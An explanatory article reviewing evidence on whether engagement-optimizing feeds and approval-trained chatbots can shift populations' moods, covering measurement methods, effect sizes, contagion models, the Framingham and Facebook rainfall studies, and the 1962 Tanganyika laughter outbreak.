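# How far optimizing systems can shift the emotional states of whole populations

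## What counts as a shift in a population's emotional state

A population's emotional state is how many of its members feel worried, cheerful, angry or sad over a given period, and how intensely. Elections, epidemics, holidays and the weather all change it. Software may now change it too, by choosing much of what people read and watch. An *optimizing system* is software that makes these choices to raise a measured score. Social media feeds are the most familiar example. A feed's *ranking algorithm*, the program that decides which posts appear and in what order, usually favors posts likely to raise *engagement*, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent that the platform records. A chatbot trained on users' approval is a newer example. Neither score measures how anyone feels, but raising it can shift people's feelings if emotional material scores well.

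*Emotional contagion* occurs when observing one person's emotion causes a similar emotion in someone else. Similar emotions aren't enough to show contagion, because two friends who are both gloomy after the same news story may each have reacted to the story. Where contagion does occur, a system could affect people who never use it through people who do.

It is hard to say how far optimizing systems can shift the mood of millions of people, partly because "mood", "shift" and "far" each have several meanings.

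### Emotion, mood and depression

Psychologists use *affect* as the general word for felt emotion and mood. They describe it by its valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is). Contentment and excitement are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Boredom and rage also differ in arousal, but both are unpleasant.

The distinction between emotion and mood is somewhat blurred. Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, describes how a team led by Beedie reviewed more than 100 academic definitions and asked 106 people to explain the difference in their own words. Scholars and laypeople largely agreed that the two differ in duration and cause. An emotion is a short reaction to an event that the person can identify, while a mood lasts longer, is usually milder and has no clear cause. Intensity alone is a poor guide because the two may feel equally strong. In one of Lane's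 examples, an athlete is irritable from accumulated fatigue, which is a mood, and then feels a surge of anger at a referee's decision, which is an emotion.

Depression in the medical sense is different. Clinicians diagnose it from a cluster of symptoms that last at least two weeks and interfere with ordinary life. These symptoms can include loss of interest, disturbed sleep and poor concentration, as well as low mood.

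An optimizing system may change people's emotions, their moods or their rates of depression without changing the other two. A video that angers a viewer for a minute changes an emotion. Such brief episodes can accumulate, and *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, a paper on how people experience sound, gives the example of mildly pleasant events that together produce a pleasant mood. But they can also fade without adding up, so a claim that a feed causes depression needs evidence about depression.

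Headlines about national happiness usually concern another quantity, life evaluation. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries by how people rate their life as a whole, from 0 for the worst possible life to 10 for the best. Feelings depend heavily on the events of the day, while life evaluations follow a person's wider circumstances, so the two can move in different directions. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, average life evaluations rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41. Over roughly the same years, negative emotions became more common in every region of the world, so someone could use accurate figures to argue either that the world has grown happier or that it has grown unhappier.

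### Asking people, and reading their records

The most direct way to learn how people feel is to ask them. Gallup's *Global Emotions 2025* asked people in 144 countries and areas whether they had felt anger, sadness, stress or worry during a lot of the previous day. According to Gallup's *Emotional Wellbeing*, 38% of adults worldwide reported a lot of worry in 2025, and 23% reported anger. Other researchers ask about longer periods. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans how much of the time during the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, with five possible answers from "never" to "all of the time".

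Surveys of this kind can represent a whole country, which few other methods can, but they rely on memory. When people sum up how they felt over a longer period, they give surprisingly little weight to how long each episode lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect. A question about the past four weeks also cannot distinguish three dreadful days from a month of mild gloom. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text* lists the practical limits of low response rates, high costs and the difficulty of tracking well-being continuously. In an experiment, participants who guess its purpose may also slant their answers. Allcott and colleagues tried to reduce this possibility but could not rule it out.

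Repeated sampling during the day avoids much of the memory problem. Researchers send short questions about the present moment to participants' phones. *Frontoparietal functional connectivity moderates the link between time spent on social media* had participants rate how negative, sad, anxious and angry they felt "right now" from 1 to 100, twice a day for 28 days. *I got all sorts of solitude, but that solitude wasn't mine*, a study of new mothers, used five surveys a day. Each morning, the mothers rated feelings from all four combinations of valence and arousal, such as cheerful, tense, calm and bored. Platforms use a variant called the *in-feed survey*, a short question that appears among the posts while people scroll.

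Answering repeated prompts takes effort, which keeps most such studies small and favors patient participants. Twice-daily prompts also miss any emotion that comes and goes between them. How people feel while scrolling may differ from how they feel that day overall, so *Adolescents' Self-Regulation of Social Media Use During the Beginning of the COVID-19 Pandemic* asked teenagers separately how they had felt while using social media and how sad their mood was that day.

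Researchers can use clinical records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital admissions and suicides, without surveying anyone. But these records mostly capture severe distress, and they miss people who are gloomier than last year but have not seen a doctor. A feed could therefore make a hundred million people slightly sadder without visibly changing hospital admissions. The counts also change for reasons unrelated to feeling, such as when a clinic opens, doctors begin to screen routinely, or a diagnosis loses its stigma.

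### Counting words

Word-count sentiment estimates emotion from the share of positive or negative words in a text. Researchers usually take the words from a ready-made list, most often one called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). The method appeals to researchers because a program can score a billion posts without surveying anyone. Facebook used it to measure the outcome of its 2012 experiment on users' feeds.

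Counting emotion words barely works as a measure of how individuals feel. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into ...*, combined data from four studies that sampled young adults' feelings through the day with the same people's Facebook posts. Participants' feelings and their use of emotion words did not predict each other. Ratings by human judges who read the posts did consistently predict how the writers felt, so the posts held information about feeling that the word counts did not capture.

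The count works better for groups than for individuals if it errs at random, too high for one person and too low for the next, because such errors average out as the number of posts grows. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, using 268,128 mood reports that readers of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* gave over 20 days. The daily share of good moods had a correlation of 0.93 with the sentiment of posts in the newspaper's forum, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Its correlation with sentiment on Austrian Twitter, whose users were mostly different people, was still 0.63. These results strongly support measuring a community's mood from its text, although the 0.93 came from averaging the word list with a machine-learning classifier. The word list alone reached 0.74, and its negative words alone had almost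 no correlation with mood in that forum (0.03).

*Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer test, which compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly survey of about 2,000 people. Negative words did well in this test. Counts of sadness words correlated with reported sadness at 0.69 in the first period and 0.67 in a later period that the team had set aside for prediction. For counts of positive words, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.04.

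Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,208 US counties and found that residents of counties whose tweets had more positive words reported lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21. Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about a quarter of the positive-word count, and people used them more in poorer places. Without those three words, the correlation with reported happiness went from −0.13 to 0.13. Word counts therefore seem safest for tracking one community from day to day, when its habits of speech stay roughly constant. They are riskier for comparing communities and for experiments that change which words people read, where readers may pick up vocabulary or reply on topic without feeling any different.

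### Emotion felt and emotion expressed

Even a perfect reading of a post would recover only what its writer chose to express. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 posts from 1,101 people, who labeled both the emotion they had felt at the original event and the one they had put into the post. The main emotion felt differed from the main emotion expressed in about 10% of posts. The figure was 2% for posts that mainly expressed joy and 15% for those that mainly expressed disgust. Writers tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added new ones.

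Ten percent is probably a low estimate of the gap, because the researchers asked people to recall an event that had triggered a given emotion and that they had then posted about. This leaves out every feeling that people never posted. What people post also depends on who will see it. *Once More with Feeling*, an analysis of millions of Facebook updates, found that people with larger and more varied networks of friends share fewer emotions.

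More information about a writer's emotion is lost when other people interpret the post. Bagdon and colleagues had three strangers read each of 1,440 posts and name the writer's emotion. On a score where 1 is perfect, individual readers averaged 0.47 against the writer's own label and 0.57 against one another, so readers shared some interpretations that the writer did not. This affects automatic tools because developers commonly train them on readers' labels. For recorded speech, *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) reports that models trained on observers' labels do worse when predicting what speakers say they felt.

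Some studies of emotional contagion are designed to measure only the expression of emotion. For example, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) state in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* that their method measures the contagion of emotional expression. If a platform rewarded cheerful posts, its users could post many more of them without feeling any different, and such a method would register a large effect.

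### Effect size

Researchers compare results from different scales using *effect size* (*d*). This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose people who see an altered feed rate their mood at 61.2 out of 100 on average, people with the ordinary feed rate theirs at 60, and the SD is 20. Then *d* is 1.2 / 20, or 0.06.

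If moods follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, an effect size *d* can be converted into a change in rank. In a line of 1,000 people ordered from lowest mood to highest, the person in the middle is at the 50th percentile. If that person's mood improves by *d* and everyone else's stays the same, that person moves up the line.

| Shift (SD) | New percentile of the middle person | Places gained among 1,000 |
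|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.8 | 8 |
| 0.06 | 52.4 | 24 |
| 0.27 | 60.6 | 106 |
| 0.37 | 64.4 | 144 |

The last two rows are benchmarks that Allcott and colleagues offer for judging their own experiment, in which they paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. The 0.27 figure comes from a review of 419 randomized trials by van Agteren and colleagues. It is the average improvement across nine types of psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness, with effects ranging from 0.16 to 0.42. A feed that moved mood by 0.27 SD would therefore match the average effect of programs designed to make people feel better.

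The figure of 0.37 is how much psychological distress worsened among Americans aged 18 to 24 between 2008 and 2022. It comes from a different index, the Kessler-6 scale, on which people report how often they felt nervous, hopeless, restless, worthless, too depressed for anything to cheer them up, or as if everything was an effort. Life evaluations also fell. Helliwell and colleagues put the drop among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand at 0.86 points out of 10 since 2006–2010. The 0.37 figure is a yardstick for how big a change has to be before a whole country argues about it, but it doesn't show how much of the change social media caused, as Allcott and colleagues point out.

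Ordinary differences between groups also give a sense of scale. In the same American sample, women scored 0.22 SD below men on emotional state, and Republicans scored 0.48 SD above Democrats, after adjustment for other characteristics.

An average effect of 0.06 SD can mean that everyone improved by 0.06 SD, or that 6% of people improved by a full SD and the rest did not change. Random error in a questionnaire makes effects look smaller because it widens the spread between people's scores. The measured effect equals the true effect times the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which is the share of variation in scores that is not noise. Allcott and colleagues' three-question index has an estimated reliability of 0.79, so a true effect of 0.27 SD would be measured as 0.24 SD. Most importantly, an effect size in SDs describes only what the researchers measured, and no formula converts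 a shift of 0.02 SD in the share of positive words into a shift of 0.02 SD in feeling.

### How large, how long, how many

"How far" can mean how large the average change is, how long it lasts, or how many people it reaches. The best evidence on size comes from *randomized experiments*, in which researchers assign people to conditions by chance so that they can attribute later differences to the conditions.

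How long an effect lasts is harder to establish, because most experiments end soon after the treatment does. An effect may last only as long as the exposure, fade sooner as people get used to a changed feed, or continue after the exposure ends. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a single survey at the end of a study. On a platform that people open every day, even an effect that fades within an hour can recur daily for years.

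Reach depends first on how many people use the system. If a feed lowers its users' mood by 0.06 SD and 40% of a country uses it, the national average falls by 0.024 SD. The total effect also includes *spillover*, the effect on people who were not treated but who deal with those who were. An experiment that treats scattered individuals mostly misses spillover, because nearly everyone around them carries on as before. Allcott and colleagues similarly warn that their own results, from some individuals leaving Instagram for five weeks, could differ greatly from the effect of a whole population taking it up over 15 years.

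## How emotions pass between people and how far they travel

Spillover matters only if emotions pass from one person to another, and it matters for a whole country only if they then keep spreading to more people. In laboratories, emotions pass between people at close range and usually for a short time. Researchers have disagreed since 2008 about whether similar moods among friends outside the laboratory are evidence that they influence each other at all.

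### Mimicry, appraisal and shared attention

The psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson proposed that people catch emotions through their bodies. Someone who sees a friend smile copies it slightly, usually without noticing. Signals from the person's own face then reach the brain, and the person starts to feel happier. People also copy voices, postures and movements, as *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns* describes.

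Electrodes on the face can detect copying that is too faint to see. *Evidence for Unintentional Emotional Contagion Beyond Dyads* describes an experiment with a chain of three people. Person A expressed joy or fear in a video, B watched the video, and C watched only B's face. The researchers recorded activity in the muscles C would use to smile or frown, along with changes in C's skin that indicate arousal. They present the results as evidence that an emotion can travel two steps without anyone meaning to pass it on. But reactions in C's face and skin don't establish that C's mood changed. It is also harder to prove that copying an expression changes how a person feels than to prove that the copying happens, since a person who is cheered by a happy face will smile too. Experiments that pose people's faces to test whether this changes their feelings have had mixed results.

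People may also treat someone else's emotion as information about a situation, which psychologists call social appraisal. A passenger who sees a frightened flight attendant has good reason to be afraid, whether or not they copy the attendant's expression. In a 1980s experiment, one-year-olds at the edge of an apparent drop usually crawled across if their mother looked happy and stayed put if she looked afraid. Social appraisal can produce a different emotion from the one observed, since seeing someone angry is often a reason to be afraid. It also works through text, where there is no face to copy, so it is probably the more important route for written posts.

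With shared attention, the emotion has an outside cause. People who know that others are watching the same thing at the same moment may think about it more and react more strongly. In experiments, sad images felt sadder to people who believed that members of their group were viewing them at the same time. This is amplification, not contagion, but an observer could confuse the two because many people end up with similar feelings at once.

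Experiments on groups show that members' moods converge, but not which route is responsible. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes one by Barsade (2002), in which a trained confederate, secretly working for the experimenter, joined groups and expressed particular feelings. The other members' moods shifted to match without their realizing why. Longer effects are possible among people who live together. *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network* (Fowler and Christakis, 2008) cites a study in which students paired by chance with a mildly depressed roommate became increasingly depressed over three months. Because the students had not chosen their roommates, a preference for similar company cannot explain the result, but living with a depressed person may be dispiriting for reasons other than catching the mood.

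### Mood modeled as an infection

Hatfield, Forbes and Rapson (2013) write that researchers have found happiness, anxiety, depression and loneliness to be "as contagious as the most virulent of infectious diseases". Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010), in *Emotions as infectious diseases in a large social network*, built a model that allows a check on this comparison. They started from a standard model of diseases that people can catch repeatedly. They then added a way to acquire the state without any contact, because people become happy or sad for many reasons unrelated to their friends. In simplified form, the model is

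dI/dt = (a + bkI)(1 − I) − gI

Here, I is the share of people in a given mood, and dI/dt is how fast that share changes. People without the mood, a share of 1 − I, acquire it spontaneously at rate a. Each has k contacts, of whom kI have the mood on average, and each contact with the mood adds b to the rate. People with the mood lose it at rate g. The share stops changing when as many people acquire the mood as lose it.

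Suppose a is 0.05 per year and g is 0.2. Without contagion, the share settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 20%. With contagion, if bk is 0.1, the share settles at about 28%, the positive solution of 0.1I² + 0.15I − 0.05 = 0.

Contagion therefore makes the mood noticeably more common in this example, but it hardly changes the effect of an outside push. If a feed raises spontaneous onset by a tenth, to 0.055, the share of people with the mood rises by 1.6 percentage points without contagion and by 1.7 points with it. One reason is that more people already have the mood, so fewer are left to acquire it. Contagion matters more when a mood is rare and passes easily. With a at 0.005 and bk at 0.18, contagion nearly triples the effect of a small push.

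If nobody acquires the mood spontaneously, it dies out unless bk exceeds g. The ratio bk/g is the average number of people one person passes the mood to when nobody else has it yet. An outbreak such as the laughter that spread through schools in Tanganyika in 1962 needs a ratio above 1, at least for a while. The usual estimate of this ratio for measles is 12 to 18.

Hill and colleagues fitted their model to the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town and their descendants since 1948. At two examinations about three years apart, participants completed a 20-question depression scale about the previous week. The researchers classed people as content if they gave the most favorable answer to all four positive questions, and as discontent if they scored above 16 out of 60 on the whole scale. By this standard 63% were content, 9% discontent and 28% neutral.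 They then compared how often people changed state with how many of their contacts were in each state beforehand.

| Rate per year | Content | Discontent |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous onset (a) | 0.18 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.006 |
| Added by each contact in that state (b) | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| Return to neutral (g) | 0.088 ± 0.006 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Average duration | 10 years | 5 years |

Hill and colleagues estimated that some people jumped directly between content and discontent, and the durations allow for these jumps too. The jumps did not depend significantly on the emotional state of a person's contacts.

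Even on these estimates, contacts matter less than everything else in a person's life combined. A neutral person with two content contacts becomes content at a rate of 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22 per year, so the contacts account for less than a fifth of that rate. Discontent is more sensitive to contacts, since one discontented contact doubles the rate of onset from 0.04 to 0.08 per year. But few people have such a contact, because few people are discontented.

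The ratios are far below those of a virulent disease. The same team's paper on obesity, *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* (2010), gives the average number of recorded contacts as about three. That makes bk/g about 0.7 for contentment and 0.9 for discontent, so neither would sustain itself by contagion alone. The figure for discontent is imprecise, and the true ratio could be slightly above 1. It could also be higher because participants knew people the study did not record, whose influence the model would count as spontaneous onset.

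The model has other weaknesses. The ten-year duration is inferred from two questionnaires, each about a single week, and someone who was content at both may have been miserable in between. The moods of friends also don't cluster as the fitted rates predict. In Big Think's *Emotions Are Contagious*, Alison Hill says that happy people clustered about as much as expected but that the clusters of sad people were much larger, and she concludes that "something else is going on."

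Other data fit the infection model less well. *Beyond Contagion* tested it on seven short-term psychological states, including conscientiousness. For a state to count as infectious in the model, only contacts already in it may affect whether a person enters it, and no contacts may affect recovery. None of the seven met both conditions. *Spreading of healthy mood in adolescent social networks* (Hill, Griffiths and House, 2015) found that depression did not spread among American adolescents but that healthy mood appeared to. Having enough friends with healthy mood was associated with half the probability of developing depression over 6 to 12 months and double the probability of recovering. *Spreading of components of mood in adolescent social networks* (Eyre, House and colleagues, 2017) found that for most components of mood, such as appetite, tiredness and sleep, teenagers whose friends were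 doing worse were more likely to get worse themselves. Low mood may therefore spread in changes that are usually too small to lead to depression.

### How a push grows as friends pass it on

The infection model sorts people into those who have a given mood and those who do not. Most experiments measure small average shifts, which are easier to describe by treating mood as a scale on which everyone can move slightly.

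Suppose a feed directly shifts everyone's mood by x, and each person also takes on a fraction c of the average change among their friends. The friends have changed by x, so everyone shifts by a further cx. That change also spreads between friends and adds c²x, and so on. The total is x(1 + c + c² + …), which equals x/(1 − c) as long as c is below 1.

| Fraction taken on (c) | Total effect of a direct push of 0.06 SD |
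|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 SD |
| 0.1 | 0.07 SD |
| 0.3 | 0.09 SD |
| 0.5 | 0.12 SD |
| 0.9 | 0.60 SD |

The same multiplier applies to a national average when only some people use the feed, provided that users and non-users influence those around them to a similar degree. In the earlier example, where 40% of a country uses the feed, the national average would fall by 0.048 SD instead of 0.024 SD if c were 0.5, and part of that fall would be among non-users.

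The formula gives the total once all the rounds have taken place. If a mood fades within an hour and friends do not meet until the evening, the later rounds barely happen. The formula also assumes that c is the same for small and large changes. Even so, spillover is only a modest correction to what experiments measure directly when c is below about 0.3, but it would make up most of the total if c were near 1.

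### The Framingham happiness study

In the best-known attempt to measure influence in a real community, Fowler and Christakis followed 4,739 people in Framingham from 1983 to 2003. They counted people as happy if they gave the top answer to the four positive questions described above. Framingham's staff had asked participants to name relatives and at least one close friend who could help find them for the next examination. Fowler and Christakis used the old tracking sheets that recorded these names to work out who knew whom.

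Happy people tended to be near one another in the network. People were 15.3% more likely to be happy if someone directly connected to them was happy, 9.8% more likely if the happy person was two steps away, such as a friend's friend, and 5.6% more likely at three steps. To rule out chance, the researchers kept the network as it was and shuffled happiness among its members 1,000 times.

They then examined changes over time. The table gives the estimated rise in a person's probability of being happy when someone close to them became happy. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data.

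| Who became happy | Estimated rise | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Friend within a mile, each naming the other | 63% | 12% to 148% |
| Friend within a mile whom the person had named | 25% | 1% to 57% |
| Friend within a mile who had named the person, but not the reverse | 12% | −13% to 47% |
| Next-door neighbor | 34% | 7% to 70% |
| Sibling within a mile | 14% | 1% to 28% |
| Spouse in the same home | 8% | 0.2% to 16% |

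Friends who lived farther away had no significant effect, and neither did coworkers. The estimated effect was 42% for friends less than half a mile away and 22% for friends less than two miles away. It also fell with time, from 45% when the friend had been examined within the previous half year to 35% when the friend had been examined within the previous year, and it was not significant for longer gaps. If these are effects of influence, they fade with distance and time.

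The confidence intervals are very wide, however, and several nearly include zero. A next-door neighbor appears to matter four times as much as a spouse. Fowler and Christakis suggest that people take emotional cues mainly from their own sex, which would weaken the effect between husbands and wives. But with intervals this wide, the difference may be due to chance.

The association also falls surprisingly slowly at two and three steps. If each person passed on about 15% of a difference to the next, it would be around 2% at two steps and well under 1% at three. Multiple paths between the same two people could slow the decline, as could friendships missing from the records or circumstances shared by a whole circle of acquaintances.

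### Acne, height and friends who were already alike

Friends may have similar moods because they experience the same events or because people tend to befriend others like themselves, which is called homophily. Fowler and Christakis tried to rule out both explanations. To account for homophily, they included the friend's earlier happiness in their calculations. To account for shared surroundings, they compared the friends a person had named with the friends who had named that person. A factory closure should affect both friends equally, whoever named whom, but a person's happiness seemed to depend more on the friends they had named. They also pointed out that neighbors elsewhere on the same block, who presumably had similar housing and incomes, had no significant effect.

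Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, used data on between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents to test whether methods of this kind could find contagion where there should be none. According to their abstract, having a friend with acne appeared to raise an adolescent's odds of acne by 62%, and having a friend with headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by 47%. Each extra inch in a friend's height appeared to add about a fifth of an inch to the adolescent's own. All three effects shrank and lost statistical significance when they adjusted for the adolescents' surroundings.

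Fowler and Christakis had already answered the same critics over obesity in *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks* (2008). Lyons (2010), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, summarizes their defense as a simulation and the observation that the critics' results were all statistically insignificant. The objection about significance is fair for acne and headaches, where the confidence intervals include zero, but not for height, where the interval before adjustment clearly excluded it.

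Lyons, a mathematician, also criticized the argument based on who names whom as a friend. The intervals for the 25% and 12% happiness estimates overlap almost completely, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Even a real difference would not prove influence. If everyone names the person most like themselves, Frank is more similar to the friend he names than to someone who names him without being named in return. His mood would then match his named friend's more closely even if nobody influenced anybody.

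The most fundamental objection is that data on friendships and behavior cannot in general separate influence from hidden similarity, however large the dataset, as Shalizi and Thomas proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010). *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change their weight, so a researcher who doesn't know about them could see one friend's weight change and then the other's, and wrongly conclude that the first change caused the second.

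Controlling for each student's earlier weight does not help, because the injury continues to affect them afterward. The same applies to mood. One friend's mood last year is evidence of that friend's hidden traits, and therefore of the other friend's, since those traits helped bring them together. So the first friend's past mood predicts the second friend's present mood even if neither influences the other. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody affected anybody, and friends' earlier behavior still predicted people's later behavior. The prediction even differed with the direction of friendship. To avoid the problem, a researcher would have to measure the relevant hidden traits or make strong assumptions about them.

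Christakis and Fowler (2011), in *Social Contagion Theory*, replied that every observational method has limits and that they had always listed homophily and shared surroundings as possible explanations. They thought it better to analyze the available data and state the assumptions than to give up on such data. They also answered a criticism, which Lyons shared, that the association between people three steps apart might reflect friendships missing from the Framingham records. They reported that datasets with nearly complete records often show this association too.

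That last answer addresses missing friendships but not similarity. Christakis and Fowler acknowledge that their shuffling test shows only that the state of a friend's friend's friend helps to predict a person's own state, not why. Framingham is good evidence that happy people cluster together but weak evidence of influence, so its percentages should not be used as values of c.

### Rain in other cities

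Coviello and colleagues used rainfall to separate friends' influence on each other from their similarity, because people don't choose friends based on which days it will rain in those friends' cities. They analyzed posts by English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest American cities over 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012.

They first measured how rain affected posts in the city where it fell. An average rainy day reduced the number of positive posts by 1.19% and increased the number of negative ones by 1.16%. They then checked whether people in dry cities posted differently when it rained on their friends elsewhere. Economists call rain used this way an instrument, something that changes one person's behavior and can affect the other person only through that change.

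Each additional positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among the writer's friends, and each additional negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones. Positive posts also reduced friends' negative posts, and vice versa. For New York City, the team estimated that a rainy day produced 1,500 extra negative posts in the city and about 700 more by friends elsewhere. As expected, future rain had no effect on today's posts. Adjusting for how often people mentioned the weather made little difference, so friends were probably not just joining a conversation about rain.

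This is much stronger evidence of influence than the Framingham study, but it depends on the assumption that rain affects distant friends only through what people post. A storm that delays flights or cancels a televised game could annoy people in dry cities directly. The calculation also assumes that a person with twice as many friends is half as responsive to each of them. And it covers only friends in different cities, who may influence each other less than friends who meet.

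The multipliers of 1.75 and 1.29 make more sense as the sum of everything that follows from a post that day than as values of c in the linear model. The contagion coefficient in the team's equation does have the same role as c, since it multiplies the average expression of a person's friends. But x/(1 − c) does not work when c is greater than 1, because each round of influence would be larger than the last and the effect of one rainy day would grow without limit. Coviello and colleagues summarize the total effect of rain as about 150% larger than its direct effect, or 2.5 times as large. Setting 1/(1 − c) equal to 2.5 gives a c of 0.6.

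That would be substantial contagion of expression, though not necessarily of feeling. The initial change in posts was also tiny, at 1.2%, so multiplying it by 2.5 gives only 3%.

### Uneven susceptibility

Using a single value of c assumes that everyone is equally responsive, which is unlikely. In 2015, Ferrara and Yang tried to measure the differences on Twitter by comparing the emotional content of users' posts with that of earlier posts by the people around them. They found that positive emotions spread more readily than negative ones, as Coviello and colleagues had found on Facebook.

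In *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent*, Takahashi and Tsugawa (2026) adapted the method to a platform where users must label each post with their current emotion. The labels avoid the problems of word counts, but they still record what people choose to share. For about a million posts, they examined what had been posted in the previous three hours by the accounts the user followed. They compared this with an average timeline, built by drawing posts at random from all the timelines in the study.

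Just before users posted an emotion, their timelines contained more of it than average. This was true for all seven categories of emotion. The increase was largest for Positivity, which was 1.6 times as common as usual and covers labels such as "hopeful" and "determined". Some emotions also preceded different ones. Happiness was 3% more common than usual before angry posts, which might reflect envy.

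Takahashi and Tsugawa measured susceptibility in the 6,908 users with enough suitable posts by calculating how often each user's emotion matched whichever emotion was most elevated in the timeline. Most users matched fairly rarely, but a few matched very often. The researchers labeled the top 15% highly susceptible and found that these users followed one another about eight times as often as they would in a randomly rewired network.

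If such people are more responsive, their clustering would increase the multiplier. Suppose 15% of people have a c of 0.8 and everyone else has 0.1. If everyone had the average value, about 0.2, a direct push would grow by a factor of 1.26. If the responsive people interacted only with one another, the push would grow fivefold among them, and the average factor across the population would be 1.7. An experiment could then find a small average effect while a minority experienced a large one.

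But the Vent results are correlational, and the method makes it hard to rule out similarity between users who follow each other. Because the average timeline is calculated across all users, people who are usually sad and follow other sad people will have more sadness than average in their timelines before almost every post. They will score as highly susceptible even if nothing they read affects them. Clusters of "susceptible" users may therefore be clusters of people with the same habitual mood. Takahashi and Tsugawa acknowledge this, and add that users may have been reacting to the same outside events. They also did not know which posts anyone had read. Random assignment addresses both similarity and outside events, which is why Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' feeds attracted so much attention from researchers.

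## Outbreaks of laughter, fainting and tics

The spread of ordinary moods is hard to detect outside a laboratory, but some outbreaks of illness that spread by sight and sound are obvious. Within weeks, most of a school may be crying, twitching or fainting. Doctors call this *mass psychogenic illness*, in which real symptoms spread through a group without an infection or poison that explains them. An older name is mass hysteria. *Mass Psychogenic Illness*, a report on one such episode, defines the symptoms as unconsciously produced, so the patients are not faking.

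### The Tanganyika outbreak of 1962

On January 30, 1962, three pupils at a girls' mission boarding school began having attacks of laughing and crying. The school was in Kashasha, a village near Lake Victoria in what is now Tanzania. By March 18, when the school closed, 95 of its 159 pupils had had attacks. Rankin and Philip described the outbreak in a four-page report in 1963, and Hempelmann tabulated their figures in *The laughter of the 1962 Tanganyika ‘laughter epidemic’* (2007).

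An attack could last from a few hours to 16 days. The average was seven days. Most girls had another attack after a respite. They were also restless, and some felt persecuted. Hempelmann concludes that the girls must have laughed in short bursts during an attack rather than continuously, because laughing quickly tires the muscles used in breathing.

| Place | Dates in 1962 | People who fell ill | Share |
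|---|---|---|---|
| Kashasha boarding school | January 30 to March 18 | 95 of 159 | 60% |
| Nshamba village | Late March to late April | 217 of about 10,000 | 2% |
| Kashasha, after reopening | May 21 to late June | 57 of 159 | 36% |
| Ramashenye girls' school | June 10 to 18 | 48 of 154 | 31% |

Pupils from Kashasha took the illness home when the school closed. Another school, Ramashenye, sent a girl home, and three people in her family's village fell ill. Two boys' schools had closed by the time Rankin and Philip wrote their report, and a primary school in Uganda had a milder outbreak.

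The counts in Rankin and Philip's report add up to 420 at most, or 363 if all 57 girls in the second Kashasha outbreak had already been ill in the first. But Robert Provine, a psychologist who studied laughter, wrote in 2000 that the outbreak affected about 1,000 people and closed more than 14 schools before it ended in June 1964. *Spasms of the Soul* (Nasser 2014), a historical dissertation, also puts the total above 1,000 and says that everyone recovered. The illness was still spreading when Rankin and Philip wrote, so the higher total may be right, but it can't be confirmed from their report. The total also depends on which outbreaks are counted together. In 1963, two outbreaks of aimless running in Uganda involved about 600 and 300 people, and some doctors treated them as connected to the laughter.

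Provine took the outbreak as evidence that laughter is powerfully contagious. Hempelmann argues that laughter was only one symptom of distress and did not spread the illness. The girls cried as well as laughed, and contemporary accounts describe despair and confusion, not amusement. The Ugandan outbreaks are the best evidence for his view, because they spread through schools in the same way although the main symptom was running. Hearing a classmate laugh may still have set off some attacks in a crowded dormitory. But if running could spread just as well, the outbreak is weak evidence that laughter is especially contagious.

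### What an outbreak needs

Hempelmann suggests that stress on the girls caused the outbreak. Tanganyika had become independent less than two months earlier, and its schools had abandoned racial division on January 1. The pupils were adolescents living away from their families, under teachers whose expectations and religious values differed from those at home. He acknowledges that nobody can now establish which of these pressures mattered. Most schools in the country went through the same political changes without an outbreak, so stress may have been necessary, but it can't have been enough to cause one.

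A more specific fear often adds to the general strain. In Dhankuta, Nepal, stories were circulating that someone had murdered a young girl near a school. *A case report of mass conversion disorder* describes how symptoms then spread among adolescent girls who were already anxious and under heavy academic pressure. Elsewhere, the trigger is a strange smell or suspicious-looking substance that convinces people they have been exposed to something dangerous.

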